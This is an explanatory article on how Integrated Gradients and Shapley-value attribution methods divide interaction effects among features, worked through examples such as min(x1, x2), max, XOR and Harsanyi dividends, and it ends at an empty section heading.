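# How feature attribution methods divide interaction effects among inputs, and why Integrated Gradients and Sampled Shapley disagree on min(x1, x2)

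## What do feature attributions measure, and what is an interaction?

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes a list of features, like a loan applicant's income and debts or the pixels of an image, and returns a number, such as a price, a risk, or a classifier's score for one class. An attribution method gives each feature a signed number, called its attribution, as that feature's share of the prediction. For example, the attributions might show that an applicant's income raised the score by 12 points and their debts lowered it by 30.

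Two widely used methods are the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, and Integrated Gradients (IG). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed IG for neural networks. Google offers both methods on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for machine learning.

Attributions describe the model. A strong attribution to income shows that the model uses income but, as Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* warns, it does not show that income and repayment are related in the real world.

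### Baselines and completeness

In this section, f is the model and x is the input whose prediction needs explaining. To say that income contributed 12 points to a prediction, we need to specify what the prediction is being compared with. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this need to the way people assign blame, which involves considering what would have happened without the cause. Most models require a value for every feature, so the user picks a reference example, called the baseline x', whose values stand for absent features.

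Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for image models. For text models, they replace the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, with zeros. They also advise choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that users can read the attributions as a division of f(x) itself. Vertex AI's default baseline is all zeros, but Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* recommends a baseline that is meaningful for the model. For a model that predicts how long bicycle rides last, it suggests the median ride.

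The choice of baseline changes what the attributions explain. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to do differently. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age receives no attribution because it is the same in the baseline and the input, and the explanation includes only features the applicant can change.

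Choosing a baseline x' fixes the quantity to divide among the input features, f(x) − f(x'). Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, requires the attributions to sum to exactly this difference. If the model returns 0.2 at the baseline and 0.9 at the input, the attributions must sum to 0.7. This requirement matters most when people use the output as a quantity, such as an estimated insurance premium.

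Completeness rules out the simplest candidate for an attribution, the gradient at the input (the slope of the output with respect to each feature). Sundararajan and colleagues give a function of one feature that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At the input x = 2, the slope is zero, so a gradient method gives the feature an attribution of 0. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires an attribution of 1, because the output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input. Completeness fully determines the attribution when only one feature differs from the baseline, but when two or more differ, it determines only the sum of their attributions.

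### Main effects and interactions

With two features, there are four points at which each feature takes either its baseline value or its input value. These corners are (x1', x2'), (x1, x2'), (x1', x2) and (x1, x2). A feature's main effect is the change in output when that feature alone moves from its baseline value to its input value. For x1, it is f(x1, x2') − f(x1', x2').

Sometimes the main effects account for the whole change in output. Take f(x1, x2) = 2x1 + x2², with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Moving x1 alone raises the output by 2, moving x2 alone raises it by 9, and moving both raises it by 11. There is no interaction to divide, so x1 gets 2 and x2 gets 9. The same holds for every additive function, meaning one that is a sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2. Those functions can be nonlinear, as x2² is, because x1 still contributes 2 whatever the value of x2.

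The interaction is whatever remains of the joint effect after subtracting the main effects:

f(x1, x2) − f(x1, x2') − f(x1', x2) + f(x1', x2')

A different grouping of the four terms gives a second reading. The interaction equals the effect of moving x1 while x2 has its input value, minus the effect of moving x1 while x2 has its baseline value. It measures how far the effect of one feature depends on the other, and swapping the roles of x1 and x2 leaves it unchanged. For the additive function above it is 11 − 2 − 9 + 0 = 0. In general

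f(x) − f(x') = main effect of x1 + main effect of x2 + interaction.

A product is the opposite extreme. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses f(x1, x2) = x1 × x2 as its running example, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the other three corners. Both main effects are zero because changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so it accounts for the whole output. Completeness permits any attributions that sum to 1, including (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0) and (7, −6).

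Interactions can also be negative. Suppose two smoke detectors feed one alarm and either can set it off, so that f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1 × x2. At (1, 1), each detector has a main effect of 1, for a total of 2, but the alarm only goes from 0 to 1, so the interaction is −1. An attribution method needs a rule for dividing this −1 between the detectors.

An interaction depends on the baseline as well as the model. Sarpong and Commey keep the product and the input (1, 1), so the prediction is unchanged, but move the baseline to (1, 0). Now only x2 differs from the baseline, so its main effect is 1, the interaction is zero, and the attributions are (0, 1).

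### Baseline Shapley and Sampled Shapley

In cooperative game theory, a group of players produces something together and the Shapley value divides it among them. The theory needs a number v(S) for every set S of players, the amount that S could produce on its own. When the theory is applied to a model, the features are the players. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several definitions of v(S), which lead to different attributions. In the definition that matches the setup above, v(S) is the model's output at the corner where the features in S have their input values and all the others have their baseline values. Sundararajan and Najmi call the resulting method baseline Shapley.

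Let n be the number of features. The attribution of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S, the change in output when feature i switches from baseline to input value while exactly the features in S have already switched.

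The factorials count the orders in which features can be added one at a time. There are n! possible orders, and in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them the members of S come first, then i, then the rest. If the order is random, the weight is therefore the probability that exactly the features in S come before i, and the Shapley value is the average marginal contribution of i over all orders. With three features, i comes first with probability 1/3 and last with probability 1/3. For each of the other two features, the probability that it alone comes before i is 1/6.

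Two features have only two orderings. For the product at (1, 1), if x1 switches first, it adds 0 and x2 then adds 1; if x2 switches first, the amounts swap. Each feature averages 1/2.

The trouble with the exact formula is its cost. It needs the output at all 2ⁿ corners, which for 20 features is already 1,048,576 model evaluations, and Sarpong and Commey regard exact computation as generally infeasible beyond that size. Sampled Shapley replaces the average over all orderings with an average over a few random ones. Google's implementation follows Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, whose basic algorithm runs as follows:

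1. Draw an ordering of the features, with every ordering equally likely.
2. Start at the baseline and switch the features to their input values in that order, recording the change in output at each switch.
3. Repeat with fresh orderings, and average the recorded changes for each feature.

One ordering covers all n features, so it requires n + 1 evaluations. On Vertex AI, the user can choose from 1 to 50 orderings, and Google Cloud suggests 25 for users who are unsure.

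How accurate is that? If the marginal contributions of a feature span a range r, Maleki and colleagues show that ln(2/δ) × r² / (2ε²) orderings are enough to bring the estimate within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For the product at (1, 1) the range is 1, since a feature adds either nothing or everything. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with 95% probability then takes 185 orderings. The bound is cautious; with 25 orderings the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.1, so a typical run might return 0.6 and 0.4 where the exact answer is 1/2 each. (With two features nobody would sample, but the arithmetic is the same for two features that interact in this way inside a larger model.)

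For an additive function, a single ordering gives the exact attributions, because each input's marginal contribution is the same in every ordering. All the sampling error therefore comes from interactions. The changes along any one ordering add up to f(x) − f(x'), so the estimates satisfy completeness however few orderings the user draws, and their total doesn't reveal the error.

### Integrated Gradients

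IG moves all the features together. Picture a slider α that runs from 0 to 1 and carries the model's input along the straight line from the baseline to x, so that at setting α the model receives x' + α(x − x'). The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ') × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ dα,

which is the distance that feature i travels multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to it along the way. For the product, the slope with respect to x1 is the value of x2. At slider setting α that value is α, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is 1/2. The calculation for x2 is identical, so IG and baseline Shapley agree on this function.

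Completeness follows from the chain rule. When α increases by a small amount dα, each feature changes by (xᵢ − xᵢ')dα, and the output changes by the sum over features of slope times change. Adding up these output changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives both f(x) − f(x') and the sum of the IG attributions, so the two are equal. This argument requires a gradient along the line. Isolated kinks in a neural network usually cause no problem, but IG does not work for ensembles of decision trees because their output changes in jumps. Google therefore recommends Sampled Shapley for tree ensembles and IG for neural networks, especially those with many features.

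In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps, compute the gradient at the end of each step, average the m gradients and multiply by xᵢ − xᵢ'. For the product this gives (m + 1)/(2m) per feature, which is 0.525 with 20 steps and 0.51 with 50, so the two attributions add up to 1.05 or 1.02 instead of 1. Unlike with Sampled Shapley, then, a poor approximation can violate completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(x') and adding steps if the two are too far apart. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough for an error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a strongly nonlinear translation model. Vertex AI allows up to 100 steps, and the suggested value is 50. It uses Gaussian quadrature, which places and weights the points so that fewer are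 needed when the gradient varies smoothly.

Sampled Shapley takes much more computation than IG when there are many features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so a single ordering in Sampled Shapley takes about 10,000 evaluations of the model. The number of gradient computations in IG does not depend directly on the number of features.

### Along the edges or along the diagonal

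Both methods compute attributions along paths from the baseline to the input, but they use different paths. With two features, the paths lie on a square with x1 on the horizontal axis, x2 on the vertical axis, the baseline at the lower left corner and the input at the upper right. IG uses the diagonal, while Baseline Shapley averages the attributions from two paths along the edges, one going right and then up, the other up and then right.

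Only one feature changes along each edge of the square, so that feature gets all the credit for the change in output. The credit can depend on which edge comes first, so Baseline Shapley averages over the possible orders. Along the diagonal, both features change at once, and IG splits each small change in output according to the slopes at that point. With n features, the square becomes an n-dimensional cube. Baseline Shapley averages over n! paths along its edges, while IG still follows one straight line through the middle.

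The routes pass through very different inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that, for an image and a black baseline, the diagonal consists of the same picture at increasing brightness, while the corners are pictures in which some pixels have their final values and the rest are black. Baseline Shapley depends only on the model's outputs at the corners, whereas IG depends only on the gradient along the diagonal. IG therefore never evaluates the model at (x1, x2') or (x1', x2), the two corners needed to separate the main effects from the interaction.

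IG and baseline Shapley are nonetheless closely related. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each feature's change from baseline to input into m small increments and treat each increment as a separate player. Each random ordering of the increments gives a staircase path from baseline to input. When m is large, a typical path changes all the features at nearly the same pace, so it stays close to the straight line that IG follows. If f is smooth, the sum of the Shapley values of each feature's increments approaches that feature's IG attribution as m grows. In this sense, IG is also a Shapley value, but its players are small increments of features instead of whole features.

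Neither method reports the interaction separately. Two features can have two main effects and an interaction, but the explanation has only two numbers, and completeness requires those numbers to include the interaction. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between features, but IG still divides them among the features, as every complete attribution must. The two methods divide the interaction the same way for the product but differently for min(x1, x2).

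## What does each method say about min(x1, x2)?

The function f(x1, x2) = min(x1, x2) returns the smaller of its two features, so it describes anything with a bottleneck. For example, a workshop with 1 bicycle frame and 3 pairs of wheels can finish min(1, 3) = 1 bicycle. With an empty workshop as the baseline, an attribution method has to divide f(1, 3) − f(0, 0) = 1 between the frame and the wheels. Neither part makes a bicycle without the other, so f(1, 0) = f(0, 3) = 0. Both main effects are therefore zero, and the interaction is 1.

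### Half each, or everything to x1

Baseline Shapley averages each feature's credit over the two orders in which x1 and x2 can switch. If x1 switches first, the output stays at 0 until x2 switches, so x2 gets the full credit of 1. If x2 switches first, x1 gets the full credit instead, so each feature's average is 1/2.

The outputs at the four corners are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the same as for the product at (1, 1). Baseline Shapley uses only those outputs, so it gives both functions the same attributions. Adding spare wheels doesn't change the corner outputs, so the attributions at (1, 300) are still 1/2 each.

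IG follows the line (t, 3t) as t runs from 0 to 1. On that line x1 is the smaller feature at every t above 0, so the output is simply t. Its slope is 1 with respect to x1 and 0 with respect to x2, which gives

IG₁ = (1 − 0) × 1 = 1

IG₂ = (3 − 0) × 0 = 0.

In the workshop, this means both stocks grow together in the ratio 1 to 3. Frames are in short supply throughout, so they get all the credit. By contrast, both slopes of the product are positive along the diagonal, which is why the two methods agreed on it.

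Any two unequal positive values give the same pattern with a baseline of (0, 0). Baseline Shapley gives each feature half of the smaller value, and IG gives all of it to the feature with the smaller value (the argmin). Van Liere and van Leeuwen's Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley equals baseline Shapley when its step size is one and IG when its step size is the number of features. With two features, those are the only step sizes, so the method has no intermediate setting for min(x1, x2).

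### Arguments for each answer

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case with the same input and baseline. They call x1 the "critical variable", but they conclude that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective", even though IG is their own method.

The two methods' attributions at (1, 3) match different tests of the model. Increasing x1 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, while increasing x2 by 0.1 does nothing, which matches IG's (1, 0). Resetting either feature to its baseline value brings the output down to 0, which fits Sampled Shapley's equal attributions. A manager deciding what to order next cares about the first test and should buy frames, while someone who wants to know what made the bicycle possible would name both parts.

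Both attributions are also easy to misread. A user might conclude from (1, 0) that the model ignores x2, although the output would be 0 if x2 were 0. They might also wrongly conclude from (1/2, 1/2) that increasing x2 slightly would raise the output.

In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) argue that giving all the credit to one feature can obscure that both are relevant to a min. Their paper introduces DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each neuron's value on the input with its value on a baseline. It then works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's change among the neurons that feed it.

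Their example is a small network that computes min with one ReLU, a standard unit that returns its argument when the argument is positive and 0 otherwise:

h = ReLU(x1 − x2)

output = x1 − h.

If x1 is larger than x2, h is x1 - x2, and subtracting it from x1 leaves x2. If x1 is smaller, h is 0 and the output is x1.

DeepLIFT's simpler rule, Rescale, treats the ReLU as if it multiplied its argument by a constant, the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its argument. At (1, 3) the argument goes from 0 to −2 and the ReLU's output stays at 0, so the ratio is 0. No credit passes through the ReLU, and x1 gets 1 through its direct connection to the output. Rescale therefore gives (1, 0), as IG does.

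Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate their objection to this with the case where x1 is larger. At (3, 1), the ReLU's argument and output both rise from 0 to 2, so the ratio is 1. Then x1 contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, while x2 lowers the ReLU's output by 1 and so adds 1 to the final output. But x2 can lower the ReLU's output only because x1 has raised it. If x1 were 0, the argument would be −1 and the ReLU's output would stay at 0, its baseline value. The rule therefore credits x2 alone with an effect that depends on both features.

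Their remedy, RevealCancel, splits the ReLU's argument into its positive and negative parts and averages the effect of adding each part first and adding it second. At (1, 3) the positive part is 1, from x1, and the negative part is −3, from x2. Adding the positive part raises the ReLU by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if second, an average of 1/2. Adding the negative part changes the ReLU by 0 if it is added first and by −1 if second, an average of −1/2. The output is x1 minus the ReLU, so x1 receives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and x2 receives 0 − (−1/2) = 1/2.

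That is baseline Shapley's answer, and the match is no accident, since RevealCancel applies a two-player Shapley value inside the ReLU. It does depend on the wiring, though. Suppose a network first computes s = x1 + x2 and then

h = ReLU(s − 2x1)

output = x2 − h.

This is still min(x1, x2), because s − 2x1 = x2 − x1. At (1, 3) the positive part of the argument is now 4 and the negative part is −2, and the same rule gives (1/4, 3/4). Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT because it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. Baseline Shapley avoids this problem because it uses only the function's outputs. The objection counts against the RevealCancel rule, but not against the argument that both features deserve credit.

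Shrikumar and colleagues also report some evidence from a trained network. They generated DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted motifs, short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. One of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences containing both motifs, so a good explanation of a positive answer should highlight both. In sequences that contained both, IG occasionally gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less, while DeepLIFT with RevealCancel never did.

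If the network had computed an exact min of the two motif strengths, IG would have given one motif nothing in nearly every such sequence, not just occasionally. The trained network was evidently less sharp than an exact min. The comparison also did not include baseline Shapley, so it supports crediting both features more than it supports any particular way of doing so.

### The disagreement sits in the ReLU

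The DeepLIFT network computes min(x1, x2) as x1 minus a ReLU. Integrated Gradients and Sampled Shapley both handle a sum of functions by adding up the attributions for its parts, and both give the x1 term entirely to x1. Their disagreement must therefore come from the ReLU, which receives a positive contribution from x1 and a negative one from x2.

*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) plots the two methods' attributions to x1 for a function of two features between −1 and 1, and the plotted values can be quite different. IG's attribution to x1 equals x1 wherever x1 + x2 is positive and 0 everywhere else, as it does for max(x1 + x2, 0), the ReLU of a sum, when the baseline is (0, 0).

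At (0.5, −1), the sum inside this ReLU is negative, so the output is 0, as it is at the baseline. The slopes are zero along the whole line from the baseline, so IG gives (0, 0). Baseline Shapley gives (0.25, −0.25), because changing x1 first raises the output by 0.5 and changing x2 then lowers it by the same amount, while in the other ordering neither change affects the output. At (1, −0.5), the output is 0.5. IG gives (1, −0.5) and baseline Shapley gives (0.75, −0.25). The methods agree when both features have the same sign, because the ReLU then equals either the plain sum or zero at all four corners and along the diagonal.

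The min function is less of a special case than it looks, because networks contain many ReLUs, and many of those receive both positive and negative contributions.

### The same input under max

If a phone uses the faster of two connections, its speed is max(x1, x2), which is 3 at (1, 3). Either connection works alone, so the main effects are 1 and 3, and the interaction is 3 − 1 − 3 + 0 = −1. The interaction is negative because the features' effects overlap, whereas under min neither feature has an effect without the other.

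In baseline Shapley, x1 adds 1 if it switches first and 0 if it switches second, so it gets 0.5. x2 adds 3 if first and 2 if second, so it gets 2.5. IG again follows the line (t, 3t), where the output is 3t and only x2 has a nonzero slope, so it gives (0, 3). Baseline Shapley gives the slower connection some credit because it would have delivered a speed of 1 without the faster one, while IG gives it none because it is the slower one at every point on the line.

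We can check these figures using the identity min(x1, x2) + max(x1, x2) = x1 + x2, which means the attributions for min and max must add up to (1, 3). Baseline Shapley gives (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, 2.5) = (1, 3), and IG gives (1, 0) + (0, 3) = (1, 3).

IG assigns the whole interaction to x1 under both min and max. The interaction is +1 under min and −1 under max, where it cancels x1's main effect of 1. This describes the two cases more exactly than saying that the feature that sets the output gets the credit. Baseline Shapley splits the interaction equally between x1 and x2 in both cases.

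### When the argmin changes along the line

Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller feature only if that feature is smaller along the whole path from baseline to input. A baseline of (0, 0) guarantees this for unequal positive values, but other baselines may not.

Suppose the workshop had 2 frames and no wheels yesterday, and has 3 frames and 4 pairs of wheels today. The baseline is (2, 0), the input is (3, 4), and the output rises from 0 to 3. At setting t the line passes through (2 + t, 4t). At first wheels are scarcer, and the two stocks are equal when 2 + t = 4t, which happens at t = 2/3. The slope with respect to x2 is 1 before that point and 0 after it, and the slope with respect to x1 does the reverse. Therefore

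IG₁ = (3 − 2) × 1/3 = 1/3

IG₂ = (4 − 0) × 2/3 = 8/3.

Frames are the bottleneck today, but IG gives them only a ninth of the credit. For baseline Shapley, the two remaining corners are f(3, 0) = 0 and f(2, 4) = 2. Feature x1 adds 0 if it switches first and 1 if it switches second, while x2 adds 2 or 3, so the attributions are (1/2, 5/2). The methods still disagree, but by much less than with an empty workshop as the baseline. In that case, IG gives (3, 0) and baseline Shapley gives (3/2, 3/2).

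Shrikumar and colleagues write that IG assigns all the importance to one feature of a min because the gradient is zero for one of the features at any given input. This is true in their example, which has a baseline of (0, 0), but the argument doesn't hold in general, because IG averages gradients over many points, and the feature with the zero gradient can change from one point to another.

The change also makes the numerical integral slightly inexact. With 50 equal steps and the gradient taken at the end of each, 33 steps fall before the switch and 17 after it. The attributions are (0.34, 2.64), which add up to 2.98 instead of 3.

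Even with the input fixed at (1, 3), the baseline can change the attributions completely:

| Baseline | f(x) − f(x') | Baseline Shapley | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (10, 10) | −9 | (−5.5, −3.5) | (−9, 0) |

With the baseline (1, 0), the workshop already has the frame and only the wheels are new, so both methods give the wheels all the credit, even though x1 is still the argmin at the input. With the baseline (10, 10), the attributions explain why this workshop makes 1 bicycle when a well-stocked one would make 10. IG attributes the entire drop to the frames. Baseline Shapley attributes part of it to the wheels, because 3 pairs of wheels would have limited production to 3 even with plenty of frames.

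### Ties

If the workshop has 2 frames and 2 pairs of wheels and the baseline is again (0, 0), Baseline Shapley attributes 1 to each feature. IG is undefined for this case.

When x1 = x2, lowering x1 alone lowers the output at the same rate, but raising x1 alone has no effect. The slope is 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, and the same is true for x2, so there is no single gradient. A single point like this would not affect the integral, but every point on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 2) has x1 = x2.

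The condition that Sundararajan and colleagues attach to completeness does not rule out this case. They require the function to be differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the points where it is not differentiable have measure zero, and they note that networks built from ReLUs and pooling operators qualify. The function min also qualifies, because it is non-differentiable only on the line x1 = x2, which has zero area in the plane. But IG integrates along a straight path, which can lie entirely on that line.

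Software still returns a result because automatic differentiation assigns a slope at a kink by convention. If the convention sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0, the DeepLIFT network has gradient (1, 0) at every tie, and the attributions are (2, 0). Writing the output as x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1) instead, which swaps the roles of the features, changes them to (0, 2). Both results sum to 2, so both pass a completeness check. A convention that splits the slope evenly gives (1, 1), as does a smoothed version of min that treats the features alike.

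Exact ties are rare among measured quantities such as income or temperature but more common in images. A max-pooling unit, for example, outputs the largest of its inputs. If those inputs are equally white pixels and the baseline is black, they are tied along the whole line from the baseline to the image.

### The figures 2.5 and −1.5

Sundararajan and Najmi also compare the methods on min, using the baseline (0, 0) and the input (5, 1). They report that IG gives the whole change of 1 to x2, which is correct because x2 is the smaller feature everywhere on the line (5t, t). A preprint of their paper gives baseline Shapley attributions of 2.5 to x1 and −1.5 to x2, and explains that x1 can be thought of as pushing the min up and x2 as pushing it down.

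These figures do not follow from the paper's own definition. With the absent feature at its baseline of 0, v({1}) = min(5, 0) = 0 and v({2}) = min(0, 1) = 0. Since v({1, 2}) = min(5, 1) = 1, each feature gets 1/2. Both features rise from 0, and raising a feature never lowers the min, so no marginal contribution, and therefore no attribution, can be negative.

The printed figures do follow if absent features are left out of the min altogether. Then v({1}) = 5, because 5 is the smallest of the one value present, and likewise v({2}) = 1. With v(∅) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 1,

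φ₁ = ½ × (5 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 2.5

φ₂ = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 5) = −1.5.

In the workshop, a baseline value of 0 means there are no wheels. If wheels are instead left out of the min, they don't limit production, so 5 frames make 5 bicycles, and counting the single real pair of wheels then cuts production to 1. The remark about x2 decreasing the min makes sense when the starting point leaves wheels out.

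The two treatments are easy to confuse because they coincide for many functions. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), the same passage of the preprint gives baseline Shapley attributions of 170 and 46. These are correct under either treatment, since dropping a term from a sum is the same as setting it to 0. Checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem with min either, because the attributions of 2.5 and −1.5 still sum to 1, as completeness requires.

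Baseline Shapley does give 2.5 and −1.5 at (5, 1) if the baseline is (0, 4), because x2 then falls from 4 to 1, which can lower the min. With the baseline that Sundararajan and Najmi state, baseline Shapley gives (1/2, 1/2) and IG gives (0, 1). Their conclusion that neither reading is obviously superior doesn't depend on the figures.

### Sampling error

The Shapley figures so far have been exact. Sampled Shapley with a single ordering gives either (1, 0) or (0, 1) for min at (1, 3), with equal probability. The first result matches IG and the second reverses it, but neither equals the exact Shapley value of (1/2, 1/2).

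With m orderings, the attribution to x1 is the fraction of orderings in which x1 moves last. This is like the fraction of heads in m fair coin tosses, so its standard error is 0.5/√m, or 0.16 for 10 orderings, 0.1 for 25 (as with the product) and 0.07 for 50. With 25 orderings, about 4% of runs give one feature 0.72 or more, and a reader could easily mistake that feature for the dominant one.

For two features the cure is trivial. Using each ordering together with its reverse gives exactly 1/2 each after a single pair.

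Google Cloud warns that attributions could change dramatically when the user increases the number of orderings. For min, the attribution to x1 can go from 1 to about 1/2. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* describes the service's attribution methods as approximations of the Shapley value, which the user can make more precise with more orderings in Sampled Shapley or more steps in IG. But more computation will not make the two methods converge on this example. IG approximates a Shapley value whose players are small increments of the features, and for min at (1, 3) that value is (1, 0). The gradient is the same all along the line, so one step already gives the exact answer.

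## How does the Shapley value divide an interaction?

With two features, there is only one interaction to divide. Three features form three pairs and one triple, and the triple can have an interaction even when none of the pairs does. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, give the example of a model that scores how much a scene looks like a study room:

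f = 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book,

where each feature is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. A book alone adds 3. No pair of objects adds anything beyond that, but all three together add another 2. A general rule for dividing interactions first has to separate the amounts that belong to different sets of features.

### Dividends

The game theorist John Harsanyi introduced such amounts in 1959 and called them dividends, as Dehez recounts in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (2015). With v(S) again standing for the model's output when only the features in S have switched to their input values, the dividend of a set S is

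d(S) = v(S) − f(x') − the dividends of all smaller non-empty sets inside S.

For a single feature, this is the main effect, and for a pair it is the interaction from the first section. For three features, substituting the smaller dividends gives

d({1,2,3}) = v({1,2,3}) − v({1,2}) − v({1,3}) − v({2,3}) + v({1}) + v({2}) + v({3}) − f(x').

The signs alternate in the same way for larger sets:

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T),

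where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set. Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform of v. In the study-room example, the book has a dividend of 3, the set of all three objects has a dividend of 2, and every other dividend is zero.

The calculation also works in reverse, since the output at any corner is f(x') plus the dividends of every set whose features have all switched to their input values. The dividends therefore contain the same information as the corner outputs, and there are just as many to compute.

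### Equal shares

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the features in its set:

φᵢ = Σ d(S) / |S|,

where the sum runs over every set S that contains feature i.

To prove this, let u_S be the unanimity game on S, whose output is 1 once every feature in S has switched and 0 until then. By the reverse calculation, v equals the constant f(x') plus the sum of d(S) × u_S over all non-empty sets S. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of differences between outputs, so the constant drops out, and we can find the attributions for each term d(S) × u_S separately and add them.

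When the features switch in a random order, the output of u_S stays at 0 until the last member of S switches, and that member gets the whole credit of 1. Each member of S is equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/|S| on average. A feature outside S never changes the output, so it gets 0. Multiplying these credits by d(S) and adding over all sets S gives the rule.

In the study-room example, the Shapley value gives the book 3 + 2/3 and the desk and the lamp 2/3 each, for a total of 5. Occlusion, which resets one feature at a time and records how far the output falls, gives the book 5 and the desk and the lamp 2 each. Its total is 9 because it credits the full interaction to each of the three objects.

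The Shapley value is the only linear attribution method that divides dividends this way, according to a theorem cited in *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023). A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of its attributions for the individual models.

### The min of n features

Suppose f is the minimum of n features, all positive at the input and zero at the baseline. At every corner except the input, at least one feature is 0, so the output is 0. Only the full set of features has a nonzero dividend, and it equals the smallest feature value. Baseline Shapley therefore gives each feature 1/n of that value, regardless of the feature's own value. When n = 2, this is the equal split it gave for min(x1, x2).

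If the bicycle workshop also needs saddles and has 8 of them, the output is min(1, 3, 8) = 1, and frames, wheels and saddles get 1/3 each. With 100 kinds of part, each would get 0.01, even though running out of any one would stop production. A feature can therefore get a small attribution even when the output depends on it completely.

The shares also depend on how the user defines the features. Suppose the workshop has the same stock but counts its 3 front wheels and 3 rear wheels separately. The output is still 1, but there are now three features (leaving out the saddles), so the frame's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the wheels together get 2/3.

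For a max with a zero baseline and positive inputs, every nonempty set of features has a nonzero dividend. Its size is the smallest value in the set, and its sign is positive for sets with an odd number of features and negative for the rest. For max(1, 3, 8), x1's shares of the dividends add up to 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3. Dividing the output in layers gives the same result more quickly. All three features are at least 1, so they share the first unit equally. Only x2 and x3 are at least 3, so they get one each of the next two units, and x3 gets the last five. The attributions are 1/3, 4/3 and 19/3, which add up to 8.

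### How opposite effects cancel

Each attribution is a sum of shares that can have different signs, and the user sees only the total. The standard example is the XOR function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its features are 1 and 0 otherwise, so changing any one feature changes the output.

The XOR of two features is 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Switching either feature alone to 1 raises the output to 1, so both main effects are 1. Switching both returns the output to 0, so the pair's dividend is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The Shapley value splits this dividend equally, so at (1, 1) each feature gets 1 − 2/2 = 0. A feature that the model ignores would also get 0, but either of these features can flip the output on its own.

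With three ones, the output is 1. Each main effect is again 1 and each pair has a dividend of −2, so the dividend of the triple is 1 − 3 + 6 = 4. Each feature belongs to two pairs and gets 1 − 1 − 1 + 4/3 = 1/3. The dividend of the full set grows in magnitude with the number of features. With ten ones, it is −512, while the output and all ten attributions are 0.

Cancellation can also give two very different models the same attributions. The product x1 × x2 needs both features, and at (1, 1) each gets 1/2. The two smoke detectors that share an alarm, where one is enough to set it off, have main effects of 1 and a dividend of −1, so each also gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024), a paper on estimating interactions, interprets a positive interaction as joint information and a negative one as redundancy. Latitude and longitude, for example, give an exact position only when the model has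 both. The attributions (1/2, 1/2) don't show which kind of interaction a model has.

The alarm function is the product plus XOR. XOR's attributions at (1, 1) are both zero, so adding any multiple of it to a two-feature model changes the corner outputs without changing the attributions. With more features, there are many more ways to do this. If we hold the baseline output fixed, ten features have 1,023 other corner outputs and only 10 attributions, so the outputs can change in 1,013 independent directions without changing the attributions.

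In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask which order of adding features one at a time gives the highest outputs along the way. They prove that with three or more features, changing the game can change which orders are best even if every Shapley value stays the same. Ranking features by Shapley value therefore can't be relied on to find a best order.

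Sampled Shapley produces some evidence of cancellation before it averages the changes in the model's output. For XOR at (1, 1), it records +1 for one feature and −1 for the other in every ordering, but it always records 0 for a feature that the model ignores. Checking the spread of the recorded changes as well as their average would distinguish the two cases.

### Why equal, and when it seems wrong

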